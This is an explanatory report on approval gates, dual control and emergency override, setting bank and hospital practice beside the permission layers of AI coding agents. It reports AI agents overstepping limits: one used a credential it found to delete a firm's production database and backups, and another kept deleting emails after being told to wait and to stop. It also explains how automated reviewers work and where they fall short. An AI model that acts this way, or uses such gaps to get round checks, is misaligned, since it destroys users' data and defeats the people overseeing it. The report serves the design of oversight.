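# Tiered authorization and emergency override for AI agents: evidence from banks and hospitals

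## Permissions, second approvals and emergency access: the basics

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts on a computer for its user. It can run commands, send payments, or read and change records. Most of its actions are harmless, but some are not. A standard example is deleting a table from a company's production database, the live one that holds its customers' data. The authority to allow this could belong to the agent itself, the developer who gave it the task, a colleague who knows what the table is for, or a second AI model, or the deletion could be prohibited altogether. Banks and hospitals have long had to make similar decisions about their staff, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from there.

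On 24 April 2026, in a case very close to the example, the coding agent Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* bases its account largely on posts by the firm's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. It hit a credential problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete data stored at the firm's cloud host, Railway. The data belonged to the live system, and the deletion also removed the backups. It took one call and nine seconds, with no confirmation step. Railway told Live Science that it had since restored the data.

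So at PocketOS the practical answer to "who could allow it?" was anyone, or anything, that held the key.

### Who may do what

The general word for this is authorization, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "access privileges granted to a user, program, or process", or the act of granting them. Access is usually granted on the principle of least privilege, which gives each user the minimum that the task requires. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent. Under least privilege, an agent with a job in staging would have held a key that worked only in staging, and it could not have read a file containing a more powerful key.

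Most organizations use role-based access control instead of writing out privileges person by person. As NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, describes it, the organization defines roles from job functions and attaches privileges to each role, and anyone who takes on the role inherits them. This is much easier to administer, but the catalogue notes that a role may open more information than the person needs. Agents can make that risk worse. An agent that runs under a developer's account may get everything the developer's role allows, even if its task needs only a small part of it. There is then no technical obstacle to *overreach*, an agent action that goes beyond its task.

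Least privilege isn't enough on its own, because nobody can list in advance every permission a task will need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes this argument and adds that many permission decisions depend on what an action means in context. Its example is an agent that proposes to delete all the .tmp files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the particular user works, so a list of forbidden commands can't settle it.

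Organizations sort actions into *authorization tiers*, classes of actions that share one rule on whether they need approval and who gives it. One tier might cover payments under some amount, and another might cover commands that only read files. A *standing rule* is a permission that someone sets in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") and that applies to all later actions of a kind. If the rule is "ask", the action waits at an *approval gate* until a person or an automated reviewer allows it.

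### A bank payment

Suppose a customer asks a bank to wire $200,000 to a new supplier. Much of the control is in place before anyone types anything. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a work program for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, has them look for separation among the people who set access rights, the people who enter payments and the people who approve them. Administrators who create user accounts should not be able to send money at all. Examiners also look at limits by amount, time of day and destination country. The payment then goes roughly like this:

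1. One employee, the maker, confirms that the request really came from the customer, perhaps by calling back, and enters the amount and the beneficiary.
2. The payment waits. The maker cannot release it.
3. A second employee, the checker, looks over the entry and approves or rejects it, within a dollar limit of their own.
4. The bank sends the money. Over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer service, settlement is "immediate, final, and irrevocable".
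5. Later, someone compares what left the bank with records from a different system.

NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance from the regulator of US credit unions, assigns the roles of initiator, approver and reconciler to different employees where staffing allows. A credit union with few staff may instead have a member of its board or supervisory committee approve wires. A developer working alone with an agent has the same reason to look elsewhere for a second approver.

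*Dual control* is the general term for requiring two people to take part before an action goes ahead. Bankers call it maker-checker or four-eyes. NIST's catalogue calls it dual authorization, presents it as a protection against insiders, and suggests rotating the duty to make it harder for two employees to collude.

Dual control requires two people, but it doesn't determine how carefully the second one checks. One bank's advice to business customers, *Mitigation Strategy*, has one user enter the details of a transfer and another review and approve it, so the second person starts from a completed form. This is a *primed check*, in which the second person already knows the first person's result. In an *independent check*, the second person works without seeing that result. Here the checker would type in the amount and account number from the customer's original request, and the software would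 compare the two entries. The reconciliation in step 5 is partly independent because it uses separate records, but it happens after the money has been sent.

The procedure also does not prevent *rubber-stamping*, which is approving without examining. The payment log shows the same two names whether the checker spent five minutes on the payment or half a second.

### A restricted medical record

A bank can usually hold a wire transfer until a second person checks it, but a patient who has stopped breathing needs care immediately. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response. Hospitals often handle emergencies with *break-glass access*, in which users grant themselves access past a normal limit, usually by giving a reason, and the system logs it for review. The name comes from the pane of glass over a fire alarm.

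Suppose a doctor looks up a patient who works at the same hospital. In the instructions from Virtua (2022), a health system in New Jersey, the user searches for the patient, and a window appears with a notice that the chart is restricted and a request for a reason. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes systems that require extra authentication as well as a specific business reason. Once the doctor completes these steps, the chart opens without anyone else's approval.

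Emergency access is controlled mainly through logging and review afterward. The system writes a log entry, and HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), part of a standard for health record software, specifies its contents: the organization, the user if known, the system, the triggering event, the date and time, the network location and the rationale. At Texas Children's, a hospital system in Houston, the compliance and privacy office reviews each access to a flagged record, and staff who had no good reason for it face discipline up to termination.

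After one break-the-glass override, the same user can reopen the record without repeating the override for four days at Texas Children's and seven days at Virtua.

"Break-glass" access can mean a rare emergency override or a routine step before opening a sensitive chart. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for a patient-held record card, describes it as a way past normal controls in true emergencies. Hospital practice is looser. Texas Children's tells staff they may break the glass whenever they need a flagged record to do their job, and the AMA complains that hospitals that flag every employee's chart burden clinicians with needless steps. A high count of break-glass events at a hospital may therefore reflect a lot of snooping or just a lot of flagged charts.

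An *override* is any act that sets aside a control. Break-glass access is one kind, and dismissing a warning on a prescription screen is another.

### A coding agent's request

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug, and it proposes to run the project's tests. In the mode where the developer reviews actions by hand, according to Anthropic's documentation, the software first checks the command against standing rules in the order "never", "ask", "allow", and applies the first that matches. If no rule blocks or allows the command, the developer sees a prompt to approve or refuse it, with the command and a short description ("Run the test suite"). The answers include yes, no, and yes with no further prompts for commands of this kind. A developer who answers no can add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason for the refusal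 before it continues.

Answering "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a standing rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, so one click at an approval gate moves a group of related actions into a different tier. Anthropic limits the rule's scope by saving only what the option named. In the bank, however, the person who changes the rules is not supposed to be able to send payments.

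The software enforces these rules, not the model, which makes them stronger than instructions in a prompt. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told a different agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, the instruction appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed her large inbox, and the agent began deleting emails. Anthropic warns that limits users state in conversation have the same weakness, and recommends a "never" rule for any limit that must hold.

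*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with many similar approval requests. A developer who answers prompts all day may stop reading them, and Wang and colleagues note that a single job, such as restructuring a login module, can trigger dozens. One response is an *automated reviewer*, a model that checks each proposed agent action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode, by late 2026 the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, uses a second model to review actions that the standing rules and a few simple exemptions have not already settled. By default it blocks changes to production systems and mass deletion in cloud storage, among many other actions, and after repeated blocks the software goes back to asking the user. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that relied on a model alone to judge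 whether an action was safe. Auto mode comes closer to that than manual approval does, though the user's own rules still take precedence.

### Before, during and after the action

Controls can act at three moments, and the bank, the hospital and the coding agent lean on them very differently.

Limits on access, standing rules and approval gates apply before an action happens. Only controls at this stage can prevent harm outright, and for a payment that nobody can recall, this stage matters most. Approval gates are usually measured by their *catch rate*, the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that a reviewer stops. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and the reviewer stops 7 of them, the catch rate is 70%, whatever happened to the other 990. A reviewer who refused everything would score 100%, so the catch rate means little without a count of the good actions that the reviewer also stopped.

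During an action, a person can override a control that is in the way, as the doctor does, or do the opposite and stop an action that is going wrong. Stopping it takes someone who notices, a control within reach, and enough time. According to SmarterArticles, Yue noticed and used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it kept deleting and she had to run to the computer. At PocketOS, a person had nine seconds to step in. TechRadar's headline *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case, at a rate of more than 460 files a second. These anecdotes can't show how often such things happen, but they suggest how little time a person may have.

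*Retrospective audit* is the review of logged actions after they have happened. It can't undo an employee's snooping on a colleague's diagnosis or reverse a settled wire transfer, but it can start repairs, expose a bad rule and identify who was responsible. It also deters misuse, provided that the user expects a review and cares about the consequences. Break-glass access depends heavily on both conditions.

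### How agents differ from clerks and clinicians

An agent can take more actions in a minute than a clerk takes in a day, and one user may run several agents at once. An approval step designed for human pace will either delay the agents or exhaust the approver, and a four-day window of access to a record lets an agent do far more than a person could in the same time.

An agent has no job or licence to lose, so the threat of discipline that backs up a hospital's audit does not deter it. The people who deploy the agent can still face sanctions, but they may not have known about the action until it was over.

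The user who gives an agent its task is often the same person who approves its actions. That approval can catch an agent straying from the request, but it doesn't give a second person a chance to stop a bad request.

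## What laws, standards and agent products require

Any written rule on approval has to specify which actions need approval, who gives it, who may override the control, and what someone reviews afterwards. Bank supervisors and health regulators have specified this for employees, and EU lawmakers have done so for some AI systems. Companies that make agents make these choices in the software.

| | What triggers approval | Who approves | Who may override | What happens afterwards |
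|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank wire transfer | Sending a wire | A second employee | Not the maker; a board member may stand in for missing staff | Someone reconciles payments with separate records |
| Restricted patient chart | Opening a flagged chart | Nobody in advance | A user who gives a reason | Compliance staff can review the log |
| NIST's general controls | Commands that the organization lists | Two authorized people | Roles and conditions that the organization sets | The system keeps an audit record |
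| EU rule on remote biometric identification | Acting on a match | Two competent people | Some public authorities, where law exempts them | The user of the system keeps logs for at least six months |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Most commands and network requests | A model, then the user after repeated blocks | The user, by approving the action or changing mode | The software lists blocked actions |

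### Payments and separation of duties

Bank supervisors are the strictest about who approves a payment. The approver must be someone other than the person who entered it, even at a credit union with few staff. This rule is based on separation of duties, a principle that applies well beyond payments. In NIST's catalogue of controls, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, organizations divide business and support functions among different people. Security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, because one person could then grant themselves a privilege, use it and alter the log to hide it. The control reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so two employees who collude can still get a payment through.

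### Emergency access to health records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, requires a procedure for obtaining the electronic records that staff need in an emergency. It doesn't specify an approver or a technique, so break-glass access is only one way to comply. A separate provision requires regular review of audit logs and similar records.

HIPAA's privacy rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that people open patient information only when they need it to provide care or services. The AMA points out that the rule does not require a break-glass step on the charts of all employees and their families. The AMA would let employees request that step for their own charts. It also tells hospitals to check state law, as well as federal restrictions on behavioral health and substance use records.

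The logging standard is more specific. HL7 International requires an entry for every successful use of extraordinary access, "both routine and exceptional", so a reviewer has to use the stated reason to tell routine use from exceptional use. It does not require an entry when a user stops at the warning, and it does not assign anyone to read the entries.

### NIST's controls for any organization

The dual authorization control in NIST's catalogue, as copied in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorized people to approve certain commands and lets each organization choose which ones. An earlier wording, in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, exempted emergencies when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. The current text only has organizations consider the risk, so each must decide when one person may act alone.

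A related control, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, covers changes to systems and is the closest fit to an agent's proposal to alter a production database. It requires two people with the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved, so a manager who can't read the command would not qualify. Both people are accountable for the change. For logs, an older wording in Tenable's *Dual Authorization* requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records of the types that the organization selects.

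For emergencies, myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms* lets an organization define which roles may override automated access controls and under what conditions. The system records each override. NIST's examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens a critical mission. These conditions are narrower than the everyday use of break-glass access at Texas Children's.

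### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be covered, though a coding agent that fixes bugs probably would not be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run. It does not require a person to approve every action. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

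A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organization that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of these systems.

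It is unclear how separate the two checks must be. A passage from the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that automatic log entries could be enough to record the two verifications. Neither the rule nor the preamble expressly stops the second person from seeing the first person's verdict. A check made after seeing that verdict might therefore satisfy the rule, although the word "separately" could be read as requiring an independent check.

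The Act also has an emergency route for police who use live biometric identification in public places. They normally need prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. If urgency makes that impossible, the European Commission's *Recital 35* lets them start without it, but they must request authorization within 24 hours and explain why they could not ask earlier. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a similar rule for targeted searches after the event, with a 48-hour limit. This goes further than a hospital's review of break-glass access, because the reviewer can stop the use and have the data deleted.

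Article 26 also requires organizations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

Most of this does not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The human oversight requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The 24-hour rule is already in force, because it belongs to the chapter on prohibited practices. That chapter has applied since February 2025, according to European Parliament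 Research's *AI Act* (2025). Technical standards are also late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Claude Code's permission layers

The same questions about authorization arise many times an hour in agent products. Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 let users limit what an agent can access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted user-written policies. Claude Code does all three and also has an automated reviewer.

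The user first chooses a mode, which sets how much the agent may do without asking:

- **Manual:** the user approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- **Accept edits:** file edits and common file commands, including deletion, go ahead inside the working directory. The user can review the changes afterwards.
- **Plan:** the agent explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves it.
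- **Auto:** the automated reviewer takes over most of the user's decisions.
- **Don't ask:** the software refuses anything that would have needed a prompt. This suits unattended jobs whose permissions somebody has set in advance.
- **Bypass permissions:** almost everything runs immediately.

According to Anthropic, standing rules apply in addition to the mode, and "never" rules block actions even in bypass mode. But the rules match commands as written, so a rule against one command may not stop a different command with the same effect.

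A user who accepts a plan also chooses how to supervise the work that follows. One option starts auto mode, and another requires the user to approve each edit. A user who chooses auto mode approves the direction of the work and delegates the review of individual commands to a model.

**The automated reviewer.** Anthropic introduced auto mode because users were approving nearly every prompt. In this mode an action goes through a fixed sequence:

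1. The software applies the standing rules. It ignores "allow" rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one for every Python command. Changes to certain sensitive files, including the agent's own configuration, still need review even if an "allow" rule matches.
2. It lets most file reading and most edits inside the project go ahead.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer.
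4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review's two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. The model reasons through the case and decides only if the first pass flags the action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and it keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from the reviewer. But it also means that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

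The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or skip review on shared systems. Some of these rules resemble the controls on bank staff. The agent may not approve its own code change or merge one that no person has approved. It may not write to the transcripts of its own sessions, which protects the log. It also may not delete a data store that it did not create and the user did not name, a description that the deletion at PocketOS would fit.

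**Permission from the user.** A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent that it "can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The permission normally covers one action.

*Hard denials* are stricter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Organizations can add their own hard denials. Hard denials restrict the reviewer more than the user, who can leave auto mode or run the command personally.

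**Return to manual approval.** After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Anthropic does not let users change these thresholds. Approving a single prompted action resumes auto mode. In a run with no user present, the blocked action fails and the agent continues with the rest of its work. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions and returns no verdict, the software refuses the action.

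The nearest thing to break-glass access is bypass mode, which the user has to enable at launch. The first time, the user sees a warning and accepts responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Later sessions skip the warning, so this acceptance covers any action in them, whereas a doctor who breaks the glass gives a reason for opening a particular chart. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, and an organization's administrators can turn it off.

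A few actions still trigger a prompt or a refusal in bypass mode. For example, a recognized command to delete the user's home directory triggers a prompt. In the terminal, no answer within two minutes counts as a no. A user can turn this protection off with a separate launch setting.

Claude Code lists the actions that the reviewer recently blocked so that a person can look at them later. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the reviewer also checks the second agent's work at the end, after the actions have been taken, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem. To check what the reviewer allowed, a person has to read the code changes or the session's transcript.

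### Codex and Bedrock Agents

OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, relies more on confinement. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes an isolated workspace with network access off by default and edits limited to the active project. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of default safe but obstructive. By mid-2026 Codex also had an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. In August, shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, Anthropic published a comparison of these modes with its own auto and bypass modes. The two products have moved closer together, since both now offer a confined workspace, a reviewed mode and a mode with few checks.

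Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, offers two kinds of human check, which Amazon Web Services described in 2025. In the first, the user confirms or refuses a proposed action. In the second, called return of control, a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. The second would suit a payment with the right payee but the wrong amount, because the approver could correct the amount instead of refusing the payment and waiting for another attempt.

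### Guidance on when an agent should ask

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for AI agents, tells organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. Its four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behavior, and user-defined limits. Banks and NIST sort actions by type or amount, but the outlier trigger also depends on what the agent normally does, so an ordinary command could need approval because it is unusual for that agent.

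Researchers, AI companies and government institutes took up the same problem at a conference in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Instead, they said, people should make decisions at defined points, which organizations choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, organizations can use live monitoring, batch reviews and help from other AI systems. The participants would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The developer would build the means for the agent to pause and ask, and the organization using the agent would decide when it must.

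NIST launched a standards initiative for AI agents in 2026, and its cybersecurity center has asked how identification, authentication and authorization should apply to them. In response to a NIST request for comments, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. But NIST's most specific texts on dual authorization and override are still its general controls, which leave blanks for each organization to fill in.

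### The choice of approver

Only the bank rules reliably require approval from someone other than the requester. NIST requires two authorized people, but only for commands that an organization has chosen to list. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for competent overseers, and Article 26 leaves organizations free to arrange their own staff and resources for oversight. Even the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches can count the system's operator as one of the two. The Singapore guidance specifies when an agent should stop more clearly than whose permission it needs.

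In Claude Code, the approver is whoever is running the session, or a model. The software can check that this person typed "yes", but it has no general way to determine if the company would want that person to decide whether to delete a production database. A company could leave that decision to the developer who set the task without violating any of NIST's two-person controls, unless it had put such deletions on its own dual-authorization list.

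## When a second approver, an override or an audit reduces harm: the theory

A company can require two people to approve each production deletion without knowing how much harm the second approver will prevent. A few simple models help to work that out. They show which quantities matter and what must be true for a second approver, an override or an audit to reduce harm, but they don't measure how people behave.

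### Two checkers who each miss 10%

Suppose a checker misses one harmful request in ten, and a second, equally good checker reviews whatever the first one lets through. If the second also misses one in ten of the remaining harmful requests, the pair lets through 1% of all harmful requests, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

This multiplication works only if the misses are independent, which means that the second checker is no worse at spotting the requests that fooled the first than at spotting any others. Usually the second checker is worse. A request that looks fine to one person is likely to look fine to a colleague with the same training who reads the same screen. The general formula is:

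*chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses, given that the first has missed*

The usual estimates of that last term come from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann explain their reasoning in the 1980 draft of Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They use five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. In the table, k is the chance that the second checker would miss a harmful request if there were no first checker, and the two right-hand columns assume k is 10%.

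| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | Second miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | about 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | about 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first checker lets 100 through. An independent second checker stops 90 of those, and a highly dependent one stops 45. A completely dependent one stops none, though the company still pays for the extra approval.

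*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that all five formulas have the same form. Each is a weighted average of k and 1, and the weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate and one-half for high. It is as if the second checker repeated the first one's mistake in that share of cases and checked independently in the rest. This limits how much skill can help. If training cuts the second checker's own miss rate from 10% to 0.1%, at high dependence they still miss about half of the errors that got past the first. Spending the training budget on separating the two checks might do more good.

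Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If a customer hands a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses, the firm can't catch the error, so dependence is complete. If the customer and the firm each prepare the return separately, their arithmetic errors are independent. A person who rechecks a column of figures by adding it the same way again is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 can look like an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the same person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction again.

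A developer who approves a command based on the agent's own description of it is in the same position as the tax firm. If the description is wrong but believable, the approval adds no protection. Two automated reviewers that run on the same model may also miss the same errors, though Swain and Guttmann wrote only about people.

They expect dependence to rise when two checks are close together in time and place, and when the checkers have similar status, training and responsibilities. A US Department of Energy standard (DOE, 1993) describes how this happens. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label and work the component will naturally assume that the operator got it right. A verifier who comes later, alone, and checks the label and position is likely to find a mistake. Real checks often lack this separation. *Checking is important for everyday life* (Human Reliability,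 2024) summarizes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, who found truly independent checks in only 1% of the drug administrations they observed.

Little evidence supports the weights. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them because the results were believable. They had tried weights of about a quarter, a half and three-quarters, but dropped them because they put even low dependence too far from independence. They advised analysts to use real data wherever it existed. Yang and Park report that the field has used the original equations for over four decades. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently.

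Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from data, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They looked at eight pairs of actions in which one operator performed both. The estimated weights ran from about 20% to 100%, all well above the handbook's figure for low dependence. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two joint failures. They list no pairs with zero joint failures, and including such pairs would have lowered the estimates. The data also concern one person's successive actions, not one person checking another. The table therefore gives only a sense of scale for an approval gate.

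The handbook covers only mistakes by people who mean to do the right thing, so its formulas don't account for a clerk who colludes with the checker or for someone who words a request to get it past both the clerk and the checker.

A second approver also adds wrong refusals. If two people must both approve a request, and each independently refuses 5% of good requests, together they refuse almost 10% of good requests.

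### When more checkers pay less attention

In the dependence model, adding a second checker does not change the first one's work. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that this holds for security staff. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. One guard might be working for the attackers (a "common-mode" failure, in which a single fault defeats the whole system). Guards might shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. Managers who feel safer might take more risks.

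Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, quantifies the effect of shirking. In Sagan's version, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack and their failures are independent, two guards are 84% effective together, three are 83% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are 0% effective.

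That collapse depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness climbed to about 92% with four or five guards and then declined slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn thinks multiplication is more realistic, because many facilities employ large guard forces, but notes that nobody has published data on how much guards shirk. Adding guards can also help in other ways. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on its most sensitive jobs.

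*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a generic security system and finds support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the result, but not that real guards behave this way.

The same arithmetic shows when a second approver helps. Suppose one person working alone catches 90% of harmful requests, and each of two people catches fewer because each relies on the other. If their misses are independent, the pair does better than the single approver as long as each still catches more than about 68%. At Swain and Guttmann's high level of dependence, each must catch more than about 83%. So if two approvers tend to miss the same things, a modest amount of shirking is enough to make them worse than one.

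### When an approval is worth requesting

Even a good reviewer takes time and can refuse actions that should go ahead. Whether to ask for approval depends on the probability that the action is harmful, the loss if it is, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, the burden of review and delay, and the harm from wrong refusals.

With no gate, the expected loss is the probability of harm times the loss. With a gate, the reviewer stops a share of that equal to the catch rate. An approval is therefore worth requesting when:

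*probability of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay + expected cost of wrong refusals*

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's proposed deletions in production is wrong, a wrong deletion costs $200,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of them. Review then saves an average of $140 per request. It takes $10 of the reviewer's time, and the delay costs another $20. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of good deletions, each worth $200 to the company, which adds about $4. The total cost of $34 is less than the $140 saved, so the agent should ask for approval.

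If one in 100,000 commands that run a project's tests does $2,000 of damage, the same reviewer saves an average of 1.4 cents per request. Ten seconds of a developer's time costs more, so a standing "allow" rule is better than review.

The same figures can be used to choose between "ask" and "never". The reviewer misses 30% of the wrong deletions, which costs an average of $60 per request, and review and delay add $30. Asking is better than forbidding because a good deletion is worth $200. If it were worth only $50, the company should not let the agent delete anything in production, however carefully someone reviewed each request.

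The rule assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss and that the company can put a price on everything. The company should count only the loss that remains after recovery, so a working backup can move an action from "ask" to "allow". The probability of harm is hard to estimate for a new agent, and a company whose estimate is off by a factor of ten will put many actions in the wrong tier.

### Why an extra prompt can reduce protection

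The rule also assumes a fixed catch rate, which is doubtful given approval fatigue. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate for the day starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point for every prompt they receive. This slope is invented, but experiments that measure the decline over a session could provide an empirical one.

Suppose an agent asks a reviewer to approve 20 risky actions a day, each with an expected loss of $100. The reviewer's catch rate is 80%, so they prevent $1,600 of the $2,000 in expected losses. Someone then adds prompts for 80 routine actions as a precaution, each with an expected loss of $1, and the catch rate drops to 40%. The reviewer now prevents $832 of $2,080, about half as much as before, while making five times as many decisions.

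One more prompt has two effects. It gives the reviewer a chance to catch the new action, and it makes them slightly worse at all the others. It lowers total protection when:

*fall in the catch rate × expected loss on the existing prompts > new catch rate × expected loss on the new action*

Adding a twenty-first prompt to the 20 for risky actions weakens review of those 20, which adds half a percent of $2,000, or $10, in expected losses. The prompt is worth adding only if the new action's expected loss is more than about $12.60, even when the reviewer's time is free.

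This can happen even if every prompt is equally risky. With the same slope, the reviewer stops the most harm at 90 prompts a day, when the catch rate is 45%, and stops less at 120. The model assumes every prompt is equally tiring and the reviewer can't tell in advance which ones deserve attention. A reviewer who skims the routine prompts and reads the alarming ones would lose less from the extra prompts.

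Grouping requests together reduces interruptions, but it can also make an approver miss more bad requests. For routine inspections, Swain and Guttmann estimate that a person misses 1% of faulty items when ticking off each one while looking at it, and 10% when looking at several before ticking them all off. These figures are the judgments of two experienced analysts, not measurements.

### Rare harms are easier to miss

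People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Swain and Guttmann describe a supervisor who tells an operator to restore a valve. They estimate a one in 1,000 chance that the operator forgets. Supervisors see this failure so rarely that they seldom check for it, and if the operator does forget, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor will believe the job was done. Supervision therefore cuts the error rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, and Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to ignore its effect.

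This estimate is about supervisors who don't look. A reviewer who has to answer a prompt at least sees the request, but has the same reason to expect nothing wrong. After approving 2,000 harmless commands in a row, a reviewer has correctly learned that the next one is very probably harmless.

A safer agent may therefore get worse review. Suppose one in 100 requests is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of those. In 10,000 requests, 10 harmful ones get through. The developer then improves the agent until only one in 1,000 requests is harmful. At the old catch rate, one harmful request would get through, but if the rate falls to 70% because the reviewer rarely sees a harmful request, three get through. The improvement is still worth having, but it is smaller than the developer would calculate from the old catch rate.

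Routine prompts make the problem worse because they also dilute the harmful requests. In the earlier example, adding 80 low-risk prompts tires the reviewer and sharply reduces the share of requests worth stopping. The half-point slope accounts only for the fatigue.

### Optimistic security and the case for an override

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complains that security systems rarely account for the risk of *not* granting access. His alternative, "optimistic security", is to allow access on the assumption that it is legitimate, and to rely on audit and recovery when it is not.

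Whether optimism pays depends on how often people have a good reason to override, how much harm a refusal would do, and how much harm a misuse does after any recovery. An override is worth allowing when:

*share of overrides with good reason × harm from refusal > share without good reason × unrecovered harm from misuse*

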